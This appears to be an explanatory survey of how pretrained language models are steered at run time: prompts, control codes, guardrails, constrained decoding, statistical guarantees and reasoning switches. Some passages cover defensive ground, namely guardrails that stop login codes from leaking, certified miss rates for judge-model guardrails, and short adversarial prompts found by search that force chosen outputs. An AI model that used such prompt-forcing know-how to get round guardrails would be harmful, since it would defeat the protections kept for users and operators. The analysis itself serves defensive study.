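# Steering a pretrained text generator with prompts, toggles, guardrails and learned intent variables

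## Where a text generator can be steered, and what counts as a guarantee

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers pretrain it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any text in almost any manner, so users need a way to steer it. Steering means getting a particular kind of text from the model with a prompt, a setting, a formal rule or a change to its internal computation, without retraining it for each new purpose.

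People want control at run time mostly because one model serves many users under many rules, and the rules change after release. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists changing safety policies, legal requirements that differ by jurisdiction, and attackers who adapt. Retraining for each of these would be slow and expensive, while editing a prompt takes a minute. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) put the cost of some leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

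Take a telephone company that uses a language model as a customer-service assistant. Its replies must be polite. Each reply must also arrive in a fixed data format, because other software reads it: one field for the message, one for the type of complaint, one yes-or-no field for handing the case to a human. And the assistant must never give out login codes, the short numbers that let someone into a customer's account, even though some of them sit in the records it reads. (The best fix is to strip the codes from the records beforehand. Suppose the company has tried, and codes keep turning up in old emails.)

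### How a model writes

The model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a four-word vocabulary in *Speech and Language Processing*. After "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. It repeats this until it draws a special end token. Researchers call this autoregressive generation because each output becomes part of the next input.

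The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In the toy example, "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) express steering by adding a control condition C, such as a positive tone, to every factor, so p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) becomes p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, C).

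Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so plain sampling can produce any text, including text the telephone company forbids. The risk grows with the length of the reply. If each of 500 tokens has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of breaking the data format, about 5 percent of replies will break it. A better prompt can lower the chance per token, but not to zero. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but that token may still be a forbidden one, and Jurafsky and Martin add that the resulting text tends to be generic and repetitive.

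### The four places

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), an IBM software library of steering methods, sorts the methods by what they modify: the prompt, the weights, the internal state or the decoding step that picks tokens. If we set the weights aside for now and add a check on the completed text, a control signal can act in four places.

The input is the easiest place to steer a text generator. The telephone company writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before whatever the customer types. It tells the assistant to be courteous and not to reveal login codes. System prompts can be long. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the one for Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words. The input can also include control codes, which are short markers that the model learned to associate with a kind of text during training.

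Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A steering vector adds a direction to them, such as one for politeness, and some intent variables also act on them. To find out whether activations carry a property, researchers often fit a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector and compares it with a threshold. The weights are learned from labelled examples, in this case activations recorded on polite and rude replies. A probe that separates the two well shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when writing.

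The simplest control on the next-token distribution is temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Changing the temperature makes the text more or less predictable but doesn't make it polite. Attribute scorers shift probability towards tokens likely to lead to a polite reply, and constrained decoding sets the probability of every rule-breaking token to zero.

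The usual measure of how far a control has moved the distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With q as the original distribution and p as the steered one, it is the sum over all tokens of p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x)), and it equals zero only when the two are identical. If a rule forbids "all" in the toy example, the probabilities of the other three words are each multiplied by 1/0.56, rising to 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14, and the divergence is log(1/0.56), or 0.58 with natural logarithms. Swapping p and q makes the divergence infinite, because the original distribution allows a word that the steered one rules out.

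The last place to steer is the finished output, where a guardrail checks the reply before the customer sees it and can block it, redact it or trigger another attempt. This suits the login codes because a separate check can assess the whole reply, while a rule applied token by token has to act before the meaning is clear. Guardrails can also screen the customer's incoming message or check the model's activations.

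A company can use all four together. Miehling and colleagues combined a method that raises the model's attention to chosen parts of the prompt with one that searches ahead among possible continuations. On a small model with 1.5 billion weights, the pair could balance truthful and informative answers better than either method alone. They also caution that nobody understands well how much each control contributes to the final text, largely because the effects don't simply add.

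### What "without retraining" can mean

People use the phrase for three quite different arrangements.

In the strictest case, the model's weights stay unchanged, as with a system prompt, a format rule or an outside guardrail. Most controls still need fitting before use. A steering vector, for example, comes from pairs of contrasting example texts. Using one also requires access to the model's activations, which a company renting a model over the internet generally lacks. Such a company often can't see the token probabilities either.

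Another method adds a small trainable part, called an adapter, and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The adapter and the original weights both contribute to the text. The telephone company could train an adapter for its house style and remove it later. This is retraining on a small scale, and Miehling and colleagues group it with changes to the model's structure.

Developers train some controls into a model once, and users then set them freely. Examples are control codes, reasoning switches and intent variables learned with the model. Users can choose among the existing settings without further training, but adding a new one usually requires it. Liang and colleagues divide steering methods into a training stage and an inference stage (inference being the running of a trained model), but a trained-in control involves both. Strictly speaking, so does prompting, because models follow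 instructions as well as they do thanks to instruction tuning, an extra round of training on commands paired with good responses. For any method, it therefore helps to ask what training came before, who paid for it, and which changes of purpose would require more.

### Hard guarantees, statistical guarantees and measured rates

The telephone company's three requirements get three different kinds of assurance, and the data format gets the strongest. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a weaker and a stronger way to secure a format. A version of GPT-4o trained to understand complicated formats scored 93 percent on OpenAI's benchmark, and adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100 percent. The 93 percent is a measured success rate, which doesn't prove that the method will work on other inputs. Constrained decoding gives a hard guarantee that every completed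 record will follow the format, because the decoder sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero.

The format guarantee has exceptions. A reply that hits the length limit stops before the record is complete, and a refusal of an unsafe request may not follow the format. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the current documentation for the equivalent feature in Claude, adds that the capitalization of listed values can vary. If the list of complaint types contains "Billing question", the company's software should also accept "Billing Question". The guarantee covers only the format, so a valid record can still name the wrong type of complaint or include a login code in its message field.

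To get a hard guarantee for the codes as well, the company could forbid any six digits in a row. The model could still write the digits out as words, because a hard guarantee covers only the rule as written, and this rule doesn't quite match what the company cares about.

For secrets, then, the realistic aim is a statistical guarantee, a bound that holds with a stated probability for a stated distribution of inputs. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get one for a guardrail made from a general-purpose model and a system prompt telling it to answer "block" or "allow". The simpler of the paper's two procedures tests each of a pool of candidate prompts on labelled attacks that were not used to write the prompts. It counts the misses and computes an upper confidence bound on each prompt's true miss rate. It then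 discards any prompt whose bound exceeds the chosen limit α and picks the remaining prompt that lets through the most harmless traffic. If no prompts remain, it returns nothing. The chosen guardrail misses at most a share α of attacks, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of test attacks.

If a prompt misses none of m test attacks, the bound on its miss rate simplifies to 1 − β^(1/m), where β is the permitted failure probability. For 300 attacks and β = 0.05, the bound is 1.0 percent. If the company compared 20 prompts, one of them might have passed by luck, so it must divide β by 20, which raises the bound to 2.0 percent. The guarantee still holds if the guardrail lets through an average of 20 attacks in every thousand.

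An average error rate can also hide important failures. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of models that fill in the fields of software commands, raises this problem for account and credential fields. If one field in 200 holds a credential and the system gets every one of those wrong, the overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point. The paper proposes a separate error budget for each kind of field. Rare fields have few examples, which limits how low an error rate the method can certify. With n examples of a field, it can't certify a rate below 1/(n + 1), so with 99 examples the lowest rate it can certify is 1 percent.

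Bounds of this type assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, but people trying to extract login codes have a strong incentive to send different ones. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested the effect of changing the data, though on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions, not on attacks. The system could decline to answer when its confidence score fell below a threshold. Thresholds fitted on one dataset and applied to another missed the error target in 14 of 16 cases, all of them with an underlying model error rate above the target.

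Kotte also calculates how often a model must decline to answer to meet a guarantee. If a model errs on 24 percent of inputs and at most 10 percent of the answers it gives may be wrong, it has to decline at least 15.6 percent of the time. Even if every declined answer would have been wrong, 8.4 of the 84.4 answers given per hundred inputs are still wrong, which is about 10 percent. Better statistical methods can't lower this minimum without a more accurate model.

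For politeness, the company has only a measured rate. Suppose people grade 1,000 replies and find 970 polite. That rate is useful, but it would support a statistical guarantee only if the replies were a random draw from the traffic the company expects, and test sets usually aren't. Ji and colleagues concluded in 2023 that even the most advanced controls couldn't guarantee that a model would never produce an undesirable output. Constrained decoding has since made guarantees possible for properties that a formal rule can state, but their conclusion still looks right for tone and meaning.

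### Whether the control can do the job

All of this assumes that the control can produce the wanted text. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) argue in *GenCtrl* that steering research mostly makes this assumption without checking it, and they borrow terms for checking it from control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines. A property is reachable if some allowed control signal can produce it from a given starting text. A model is controllable for that property if the property is reachable from all starting texts, or from a stated share of them. For example, a polite reply is surely reachable from a mild question about a bill, but we would need to test whether one is reachable from a customer's fourth furious message.

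Calibration is how closely the amount delivered matches the amount requested. A request for "slightly warmer" text should produce text that is slightly warmer. Turning a control up doesn't always give more of the property. When Miehling and colleagues raised the strength of the attention method on a small model, instruction following was best at a setting of roughly 10 to 15. Above that range, both instruction following and text quality got worse.

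A side effect is a change nobody asked for, such as polite replies also becoming longer and vaguer. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured side effects on 2,048 rewriting requests that named changes in reading difficulty, formality, variety of words or length. They treated each rewrite as a movement in a space with those four dimensions and split it into a part along the request and a part perpendicular to it. For Llama 3.3, which had the smallest side effects of the models tested, the perpendicular part was typically 0.72 times as long as the whole movement. Rewording the prompt hardly helped, but generating many rewrites and keeping the one closest to the request did, though it took more computation. The model could therefore produce better rewrites than it usually did in a single attempt.

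## Prompts: the GenCtrl test of whether a model can be controlled

Prompts take the least effort of any control signal, and nearly everyone tries them first. They also do well against more invasive methods. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* that prompts beat steering vectors overall on models with 7 to 9 billion weights. But prompting is mostly trial and error. Suppose the telephone company wants moderately formal replies but keeps getting very formal ones, even after rewriting the system prompt six times. It still doesn't know whether a seventh version could work or whether no prompt can.

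Cheng and colleagues built GenCtrl, an open-source toolkit from January 2026, to estimate the answer. It treats a conversation as a control system, the kind of mathematical object that engineers use to describe a thermostat or an autopilot. The state xₜ is the text: first a starting text x₀, such as a customer's opening message, and then the model's latest reply. The input uₜ is whatever someone can set from outside, in this case a prompt. The dynamics φ are the model itself, which turns the conversation so far into the next reply. A readout h converts that reply into a measurement yₜ, such as a formality score between 0 and 1. In symbols:

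xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀) and yₜ = h(xₜ)

Each step of t is a whole turn of the conversation, not a single token. When a user complains that the last reply was too formal, the complaint acts as feedback. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Norbert Wiener identified feedback in 1948 as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems. GenCtrl needs only the input and output text, so the company could run it on a rented model.

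### Reachable and controllable sets

The reachable set of a starting text x₀ contains every measurement that some sequence of allowed inputs can produce from it after t turns. Because one unusual starting text could prevent full controllability, Cheng and colleagues also define the α-controllable set, which contains the measurements that at least a fraction 1 − α of starting texts can reach. Their example has four starting texts ("Hi", "Hello", "Hey" and an empty one) and prompts asking for a sentence of length 1 to 10. If exactly three of the four texts, not necessarily the same three each time, can reach each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8, those lengths make up the controllable set for α = 0.25.

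GenCtrl uses two approximations to measure these sets. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a formality score can take only countably many values, and perhaps no text scores exactly 0.3333. GenCtrl therefore accepts any score within a tolerance γ and sorts the scores into N bins. With γ = 0.1, a scale from 0 to 1 has ten bins. GenCtrl also ignores any bin that the prompts reach with a probability below a threshold p, because no finite sample can rule out a sufficiently rare outcome.

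### How many dialogues the test needs

The first theorem says how many outputs m to sample from each starting text:

m ≥ max(N, log(δ_R/N) / log(1 − p))

With that many samples, the sample covers every bin of probability p or more with confidence at least 1 − δ_R, regardless of how the model works. Each sample misses a given bin of this kind with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this bound equal to δ_R and solving for m gives the formula.

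GenCtrl then repeats the sampling for k starting texts and keeps only the bins that turn up for all of them. The second theorem gives the number of starting texts:

k ≥ log(ε · δ_C) / log(1 − α)

If less than a share 1 − α of starting texts can reach a bin, the probability that the bin is kept after k random draws is below (1 − α)^k. According to the theorem, this implies that the wrongly kept bins have a total weight below ε, where a bin's weight is the share of starting texts that reach it. This conclusion holds with confidence at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k.

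Suppose the telephone company sorts formality into ten bins and ignores outcomes rarer than 5 percent. With N = 10, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.0001, the first formula gives m = 225 dialogues per starting text. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, the second gives k = 57 starting texts. The company has to run 57 × 225 = 12,825 dialogues, and its confidence in the result is 0.95 × 0.9999⁵⁷, or about 94 percent. δ_R has to be tiny because the chance of error builds up over the 57 texts. With δ_R = 0.05, the company would need only 104 dialogues per text, but its overall confidence would fall to about 5 percent.

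The first formula recommends more samples than necessary. Cheng and colleagues tested it on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, by running the procedure 200 times and using 10,000 scored replies to approximate the truth. The recommended 104 samples met the promised 95 percent confidence, but about 40 would have been enough.

A pass in this test is stronger evidence than a fail. Every bin that passes lies within the tolerance of replies that the model actually wrote, and a bin that fewer than 90 percent of starting texts can reach would pass all 57 draws at most 0.25 percent of the time. The proof of the second theorem treats the sampled sets as exact, but they can also contain bins rarer than p. A pass therefore means that for nearly every starting text, some prompt worked, though perhaps rarely. Cheng and colleagues' claim that the procedure produces no false negatives holds only for bins that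 every starting text can reach. A bin that 95 percent of starting texts can reach belongs in the controllable set for α = 0.1, yet it would pass all 57 draws only about 5 percent of the time, because a single starting text that cannot reach it is enough to produce a verdict of "not controllable".

### Asking small models for a set formality

In the main experiment, three models had to write a very short story with a given formality, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The models were SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, which have about 3 or 4 billion weights each. A separate model supplied neutral conversation openings as starting texts, and a neural classifier scored the formality of each reply. The zero-shot prompt stated only the request. The five-shot prompt added five examples, from "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" at 100 percent formal down to "hey man how's it goin" at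 0. After each miss, an automatic message stated whether the reply was too formal or too informal and gave its score and the score the user wanted. The dialogue ran for up to five turns.

With zero-shot prompts, none of the models covered the whole range within five turns, and all three tended to produce formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Qwen3-4B was also the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale. For Qwen and Gemma, five examples and a single turn worked better than no examples and five turns of feedback. For SmolLM, the five turns of feedback worked better.

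The models often overshot the target, even with feedback on each reply. In one sample dialogue, Qwen3-4B was asked for 96.31 percent formality and wrote a text that scored 99.72. Told that this was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64. It then changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and finally back to "at once", but the scores hardly moved. The experiment still counts the target as reached, because the miss is within the tolerance of 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Lower targets went better. When asked for 25.65 percent, the model adapted the nearest example and scored 12.27, then scored 25.24 on its second attempt.

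To test the effect of size, Cheng and colleagues ran zero-shot prompts on versions of Qwen with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Coverage rose with size across the whole range. Calibration improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off. The 14-billion-weight version still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while random scores would miss by 0.33. The much smaller Qwen3-4B missed by only 0.09 when given five good examples, which suggests that such examples improve calibration more than making the model a few times larger, at least for formality.

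All of these are small models, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. The trend with size gives some reason to expect better results from them, but this experiment can't establish what those results would be. Even among the small models, success at one task was little help in predicting success at another. When the request was for a sentence with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61 percent of the range and SmolLM3-3B covered 18 percent. Qwen3-4B, which excelled at the formality test, covered 7 percent and tended to fall back on stock sentences about the quick brown fox.

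A model can also have either coverage or calibration without the other. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an odd or even number as requested, but it failed the controllability test because its answers depended too much on the starting text. Two image generators covered the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and delivered saturation stayed below 0.1.

### What the guarantee covers

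Full coverage for Qwen3-4B is a statistical guarantee that holds only for the exact set-up tested. Cheng and colleagues say the guarantee doesn't carry over to other starting texts, other prompts or another readout.

The starting texts in the formality test had nothing to do with formality. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work by Wolf and colleagues, which found that models need a longer interaction when the conversation so far conflicts with the request. The telephone company therefore can't infer much from a good result on friendly openings about how the model will answer a customer's fourth furious message. It would have to test the model on a sample of furious conversations. The readout matters just as much, because the guarantee covers only the number that the classifier gives. If the classifier measures formality differently from the company, a model that passes the test may not meet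 the company's standard.

Full coverage also means only that a suitable prompt exists. The toolkit keeps every dialogue, so the company can look up what worked on the texts it sampled, but it doesn't provide a rule for picking the right prompt for each new customer's message. Control engineers call finding such a rule controller design, and Cheng and colleagues leave it for later work.

If an outcome is missing, fewer than a share p of the sampled prompts would produce it. With p = 0.05, the company could therefore overlook a working prompt that turns up once in a hundred draws. Catching rarer outcomes takes more samples. Cheng and colleagues sketch a test of whether prompts can move a toxicity score to any point between 0 and 0.4, with eight bins, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. Their formula requires 5,073 samples for this, though they give 2,204, apparently because they mixed logarithms with different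 bases. For login codes, changing p wouldn't help much, because an attacker doesn't draw prompts from the company's distribution.

### Earlier theory: any meaning, any token

Two papers from 2023 had already applied control theory to prompting. After users had coaxed spooky and outrageous replies out of a popular chatbot, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) examined in *Taming AI Bots* whether a user could steer a model into any state. Nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, so they limited the question to "meaningful" sentences, which they define as anything that someone could put together from pieces of text on the Internet, whether or not it is true or sensible. They define a meaning as a class of sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent.

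"Taming AI Bots" first shows that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with some small probability. This is a weak claim, since softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. The paper then defines a stronger notion, controllability, which requires a prompt that leads to the target almost certainly in a finite number of steps. It concludes that chatbots also meet this requirement.

The conclusion depends on a postulate. Soatto and colleagues assume that the model's map from one meaning to the next is effectively a bijection (a one-to-one pairing) and that prompt engineering can invert it, which already assumes most of what they set out to show. Their formal sufficient condition is just as demanding: with the rest of the context fixed, the choice of one token must be enough to produce every possible next token. The experiments address a different question, whether one internal representation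 can serve both for choosing tokens and for representing meaning. Cheng and colleagues cite the paper as an example of theory that often relies on impractical assumptions. Soatto and colleagues still make a fair point about security, that whatever lets a user steer a model also lets an attacker steer it. They recommend safeguards on both inputs and outputs, though filters also have provable limits.

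In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava and colleagues took short excerpts from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the excerpt, would make a chosen token the model's next output. They call a model k–ε controllable if prompts of up to k tokens succeed for all but a share ε of the cases. The search tried prompts of one to three tokens first, then four, six, eight and ten, and could use any tokens, whether or not they formed readable text.

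On 5,000 excerpts and three models with 7 to 40 billion weights, the search found prompts that forced the actual next token at least 97 percent of the time. It could force a target among the model's 75 most likely tokens at least 85 percent of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the whole range of tokens, likely and unlikely, the success rate on Falcon-7B was 46 percent. The successes included some tokens that the model had ranked among the least likely. These rates are lower bounds, because the search can miss prompts that work. They also apply to only one token, while a reply can have hundreds.

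Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a prompt can change the output of one self-attention layer, the part of a model in which each token's vector takes in information from the others. They compared the layer's output on the existing text alone with the desired output. At each position, part of the actual output points along the target and part is perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular part is longer than k · c at any position, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. The number c depends on the existing text, the layer's weights and the largest allowed token vectors. The bound grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts can overcome more. The theorem doesn't extend to a whole model, which stacks many such layers with other components in between.

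GenCtrl draws ordinary requests at random, while Bhargava and colleagues searched for a single string that works. Even if a GenCtrl test fails because an outcome never appears in thousands of sampled dialogues, a few strange tokens could still produce it. This hardly matters for the telephone company's tone of voice, because nobody there will write such prompts, but it matters a great deal for its login codes.

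### Missing the target and moving something else

GenCtrl measured one property at a time in these tests. A model could cover the full range of formality and still make every formal reply longer and harder to read. The same mathematics works for several properties at once, but the number of bins multiplies. Four properties with ten bins each can give up to 10,000 combinations, and p then has to drop to about 0.0001, or evenly spread outcomes would all fall below it. With δ_R = 0.0001, the first formula requires 184,198 dialogues per starting text, or about 10.5 million for 57 starting texts. Real properties tend to vary together, which reduces the number somewhat. For such cases, Cheng and colleagues suggest coarse bins like safe and unsafe.

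Chang and colleagues, whose study of rewriting requests appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, measure the error of each reply instead. In their four-dimensional space of text properties, let z₀ be the position of the source text, z* the position requested and ẑ the position of the rewrite. The steering error is the distance from z* to ẑ, and it splits in two:

- **Miscalibration** is the part of z* − ẑ that runs parallel to the request, divided by the distance requested, ‖z* − z₀‖.
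- **Side effects** are the part perpendicular to the request, divided by the distance actually moved, ‖ẑ − z₀‖.

For example, a text scored on only two coordinates might get 0.4 for both difficulty and formality. The user wants a difficulty of 0.8 and no change in formality, but the model returns a text that scores 0.7 on both. The steering error is 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which is fairly mild. The side-effect score is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71, because the text moved as far in formality as in difficulty. This is close to Llama 3.3's median of 0.72.

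Llama 3.3 had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking positions at random. Larger models mainly got better at making the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version, and part of what remains may come from vague words like "slightly" and "much" in the prompts. Side effects barely decreased with model size, in this family or in the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

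A likely reason is that the models associate some properties with each other. Asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions. The telephone company's request would be of the second kind, since it presumably wants replies that are formal and easy to read.

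Better wording brought the amount of change closer to what was requested but hardly reduced side effects. For the smaller Llama 3.1, Chang and colleagues added instructions on how to alter each property and removed the line about leaving everything else alone, and median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Picking the best of four attempts worked better, lowering the same model's error to 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4.1. Beyond four attempts, each doubling lowered the error by at most 0.031. This method also requires scoring the attempts automatically, which is easy when the property is word count but hard when it is something like tact.

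Chang and colleagues then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for a low steering error. This changes the model's weights, so it is no longer steering by prompt alone. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, the mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, well below the 0.210 from picking the best of 128 attempts. The mean side-effect score rose from 0.147 to 0.160, but this comparison favors the untrained model, which copied the source text unchanged in 13 percent of cases and so produced no side effects in them. Training also closed the gap in side effects between the easier requests, which move the two properties together, and the harder ones, which pull them apart. This was mainly because side effects rose on the easier requests, from 0.216 to 0.322, while they fell only slightly on the harder ones, from 0.330 to 0.317.

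In one example from Chang and colleagues, the trained model had to make a news story about a television talent show less formal, and it filled the text with "like", "totally" and "you know". The formality score depends on parts of speech, so the added adverbs and interjections lowered it as intended. But the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, and the new version was harder to read than the original.

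## Control codes and toggles: from CTRL to reasoning switches

Developers can train a model to respond to control codes instead of searching for a prompt that works. Some of these codes are toggles, which have only a few settings, such as reasoning on or off.

### CTRL

The best-known early model with control codes is CTRL, from the software company Salesforce. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained the model, which has 1.63 billion weights, on 140 gigabytes of text marked with codes for its source or type. They didn't have to label the text by hand because the labels came with the data: Wikipedia articles had one code, Amazon product reviews another, and posts from a Reddit forum the code for that forum. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* puts the total at over 50. The researchers cut the text into sequences of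 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's code at the start of each, so the model learned to predict text that followed a code.

The code c is the control condition in every factor of the text's probability:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Training adjusts CTRL's weights to raise the probability of each text given its control code. Because the code affects even the first token, CTRL can generate text without a prompt.

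With the code for horror stories, the model continued the opening "A knife" with "handle pulled through the open hole in the front", then a scream and a spider. With the code for reviews, it continued with "is a tool and this one does the job well" and added a rating of 4.0. Users can combine codes, for example by following the reviews code with a rating of 1.0 to get a complaint. For some of the training text the code was a web address, and invented addresses work too. An invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced a story about Bush and Blair when it contained the year 2007, and one about Trump and May when it contained 2018. Keskar and colleagues printed samples like these without success rates, so we don't know how often a code fails.

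Bayes' rule turns the same model into a guesser of a text's source:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

To use it, we compute how probable the text is under each code and multiply by p(c), the probability we gave that source before seeing the text. Suppose there are only two codes, reviews and horror, and a sentence is four times as probable under reviews. If we start with equal probabilities, the sentence comes from a review with probability 0.8. If we instead assume that 90 percent of text is horror, the probability drops to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or 0.31. Keskar and colleagues chose equal starting probabilities because using each source's true share of the training data favored the largest sources too heavily.

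For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", the model's top source was a legal advice forum, which is sensible. But a small change in the text can change the result. For "Global warming is a lie.", the top source was a forum for unpopular opinions, and deleting the full stop changed it to a forum for simple explanations.

### Prefix-tuning: a code added afterwards

CTRL took about two weeks to train on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) notes that a model trained this way can use only the control codes in its dataset.

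Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, found a much cheaper way to add something like a code to a finished model. In a model such as GPT-2, later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones through attention. Prefix-tuning places a few extra positions in front of the text, ten by default, with no real tokens in them. Their activations are free numbers stored in a matrix P, while the frozen model LM computes all the others as usual:

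hᵢ = P[i] if position i is in the prefix, and hᵢ = LM(zᵢ, h₁, …, hᵢ₋₁) otherwise

Here zᵢ is the token at position i and hᵢ is its activations at all layers. Training on examples of the task adjusts only P. Adjusting P directly was unstable, so Li and Liang used an extra network to generate it from a smaller matrix, then discarded the network after training.

For turning data tables into sentences, a prefix of about 250,000 numbers, or 0.1 percent of the model's parameters, did about as well as retraining the whole model. Prefixes did less well at summarizing news articles. On a measure of overlap with human summaries, full retraining scored 37.25, a 0.1 percent prefix scored 35.05, and a 2 percent prefix scored 36.05. A prefix is more flexible than a written prompt because it can take values that no word has, but people can't read it, and training it requires access to the model's internals.

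### Reasoning switches

Instruction tuning has since made most of CTRL's codes unnecessary, because a user who wants a horror story can ask for one. Controls trained into a model now matter mainly for reasoning. Many current models can write a long chain of thought, working through the problem before they answer. This helps with hard problems but is slower and costs more, so developers provide a switch. The telephone company might turn reasoning on for a disputed bill and off for a question about opening hours.

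Alibaba's Qwen3 models are a convenient example because anyone can download them. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the largest models to reason, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. In the examples without reasoning, the user's message ends with a "no think" flag and the reply starts with an empty reasoning block, which is an opening marker followed directly by a closing marker. When a conversation contains several flags, the model learns to follow the last one. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller models learned both modes by imitating the larger ones.

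Users can also set the switch in software, which then writes the empty block before the model continues the text. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares the two versions of a Qwen3 prompt, which differ only in the empty block. Because the software writes it, the block is certain to be empty, but the model can still reason in the text that follows.

Other models have several levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI trained its downloadable gpt-oss models at low, medium and high levels, which users choose with a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The developers of K2-V2, another open model, taught it three special tokens, one per level, using training examples produced by the larger gpt-oss model (*K2-V2*, 2025).

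### Does "off" mean off?

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off, using two sets of mathematics problems (MATH500 and the harder AIME24) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no reasoning mode. They measured answer length and counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which are typical of a model rethinking its work.

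| Test | Tokens per answer: on | Off | Older model | Reflection words in all answers: on | Off | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4,384 | 958 | 703 | 83,703 | 646 | 0 |
| AIME24 | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 | 12,184 | 184 | 0 |
| GPQA | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 | 66,152 | 616 | 0 |

Switching reasoning off removes more than 98 percent of the reflection words on every test, but some remain, and the answers are longer than the older model's. On one geometry problem with reasoning off, Qwen3-8B left the reasoning block empty and worked through the steps in the reply instead. It wrote "Wait — this is not correct" but still got the wrong answer.

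Wang and colleagues also used another model to judge answers from three sizes of Qwen3. It found reasoning in the visible text of 92 to 100 percent of the off-mode answers. This figure probably overstates the failure. The paper's sample problem includes the instruction "reason step by step", which requests the reasoning that the switch was supposed to stop. They also didn't have the judge grade the older model's answers, and its ordinary worked solutions might have counted as reasoning too.

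Wang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence by training three versions of one Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 examples each, one only on examples with reasoning, one only on examples without it, and one on a mixture. On MATH500, with reasoning switched off, the mixed version wrote 2,971 tokens per answer and solved 77 percent of the problems. The version that had never seen reasoning examples wrote 430 tokens per answer and solved 53 percent.

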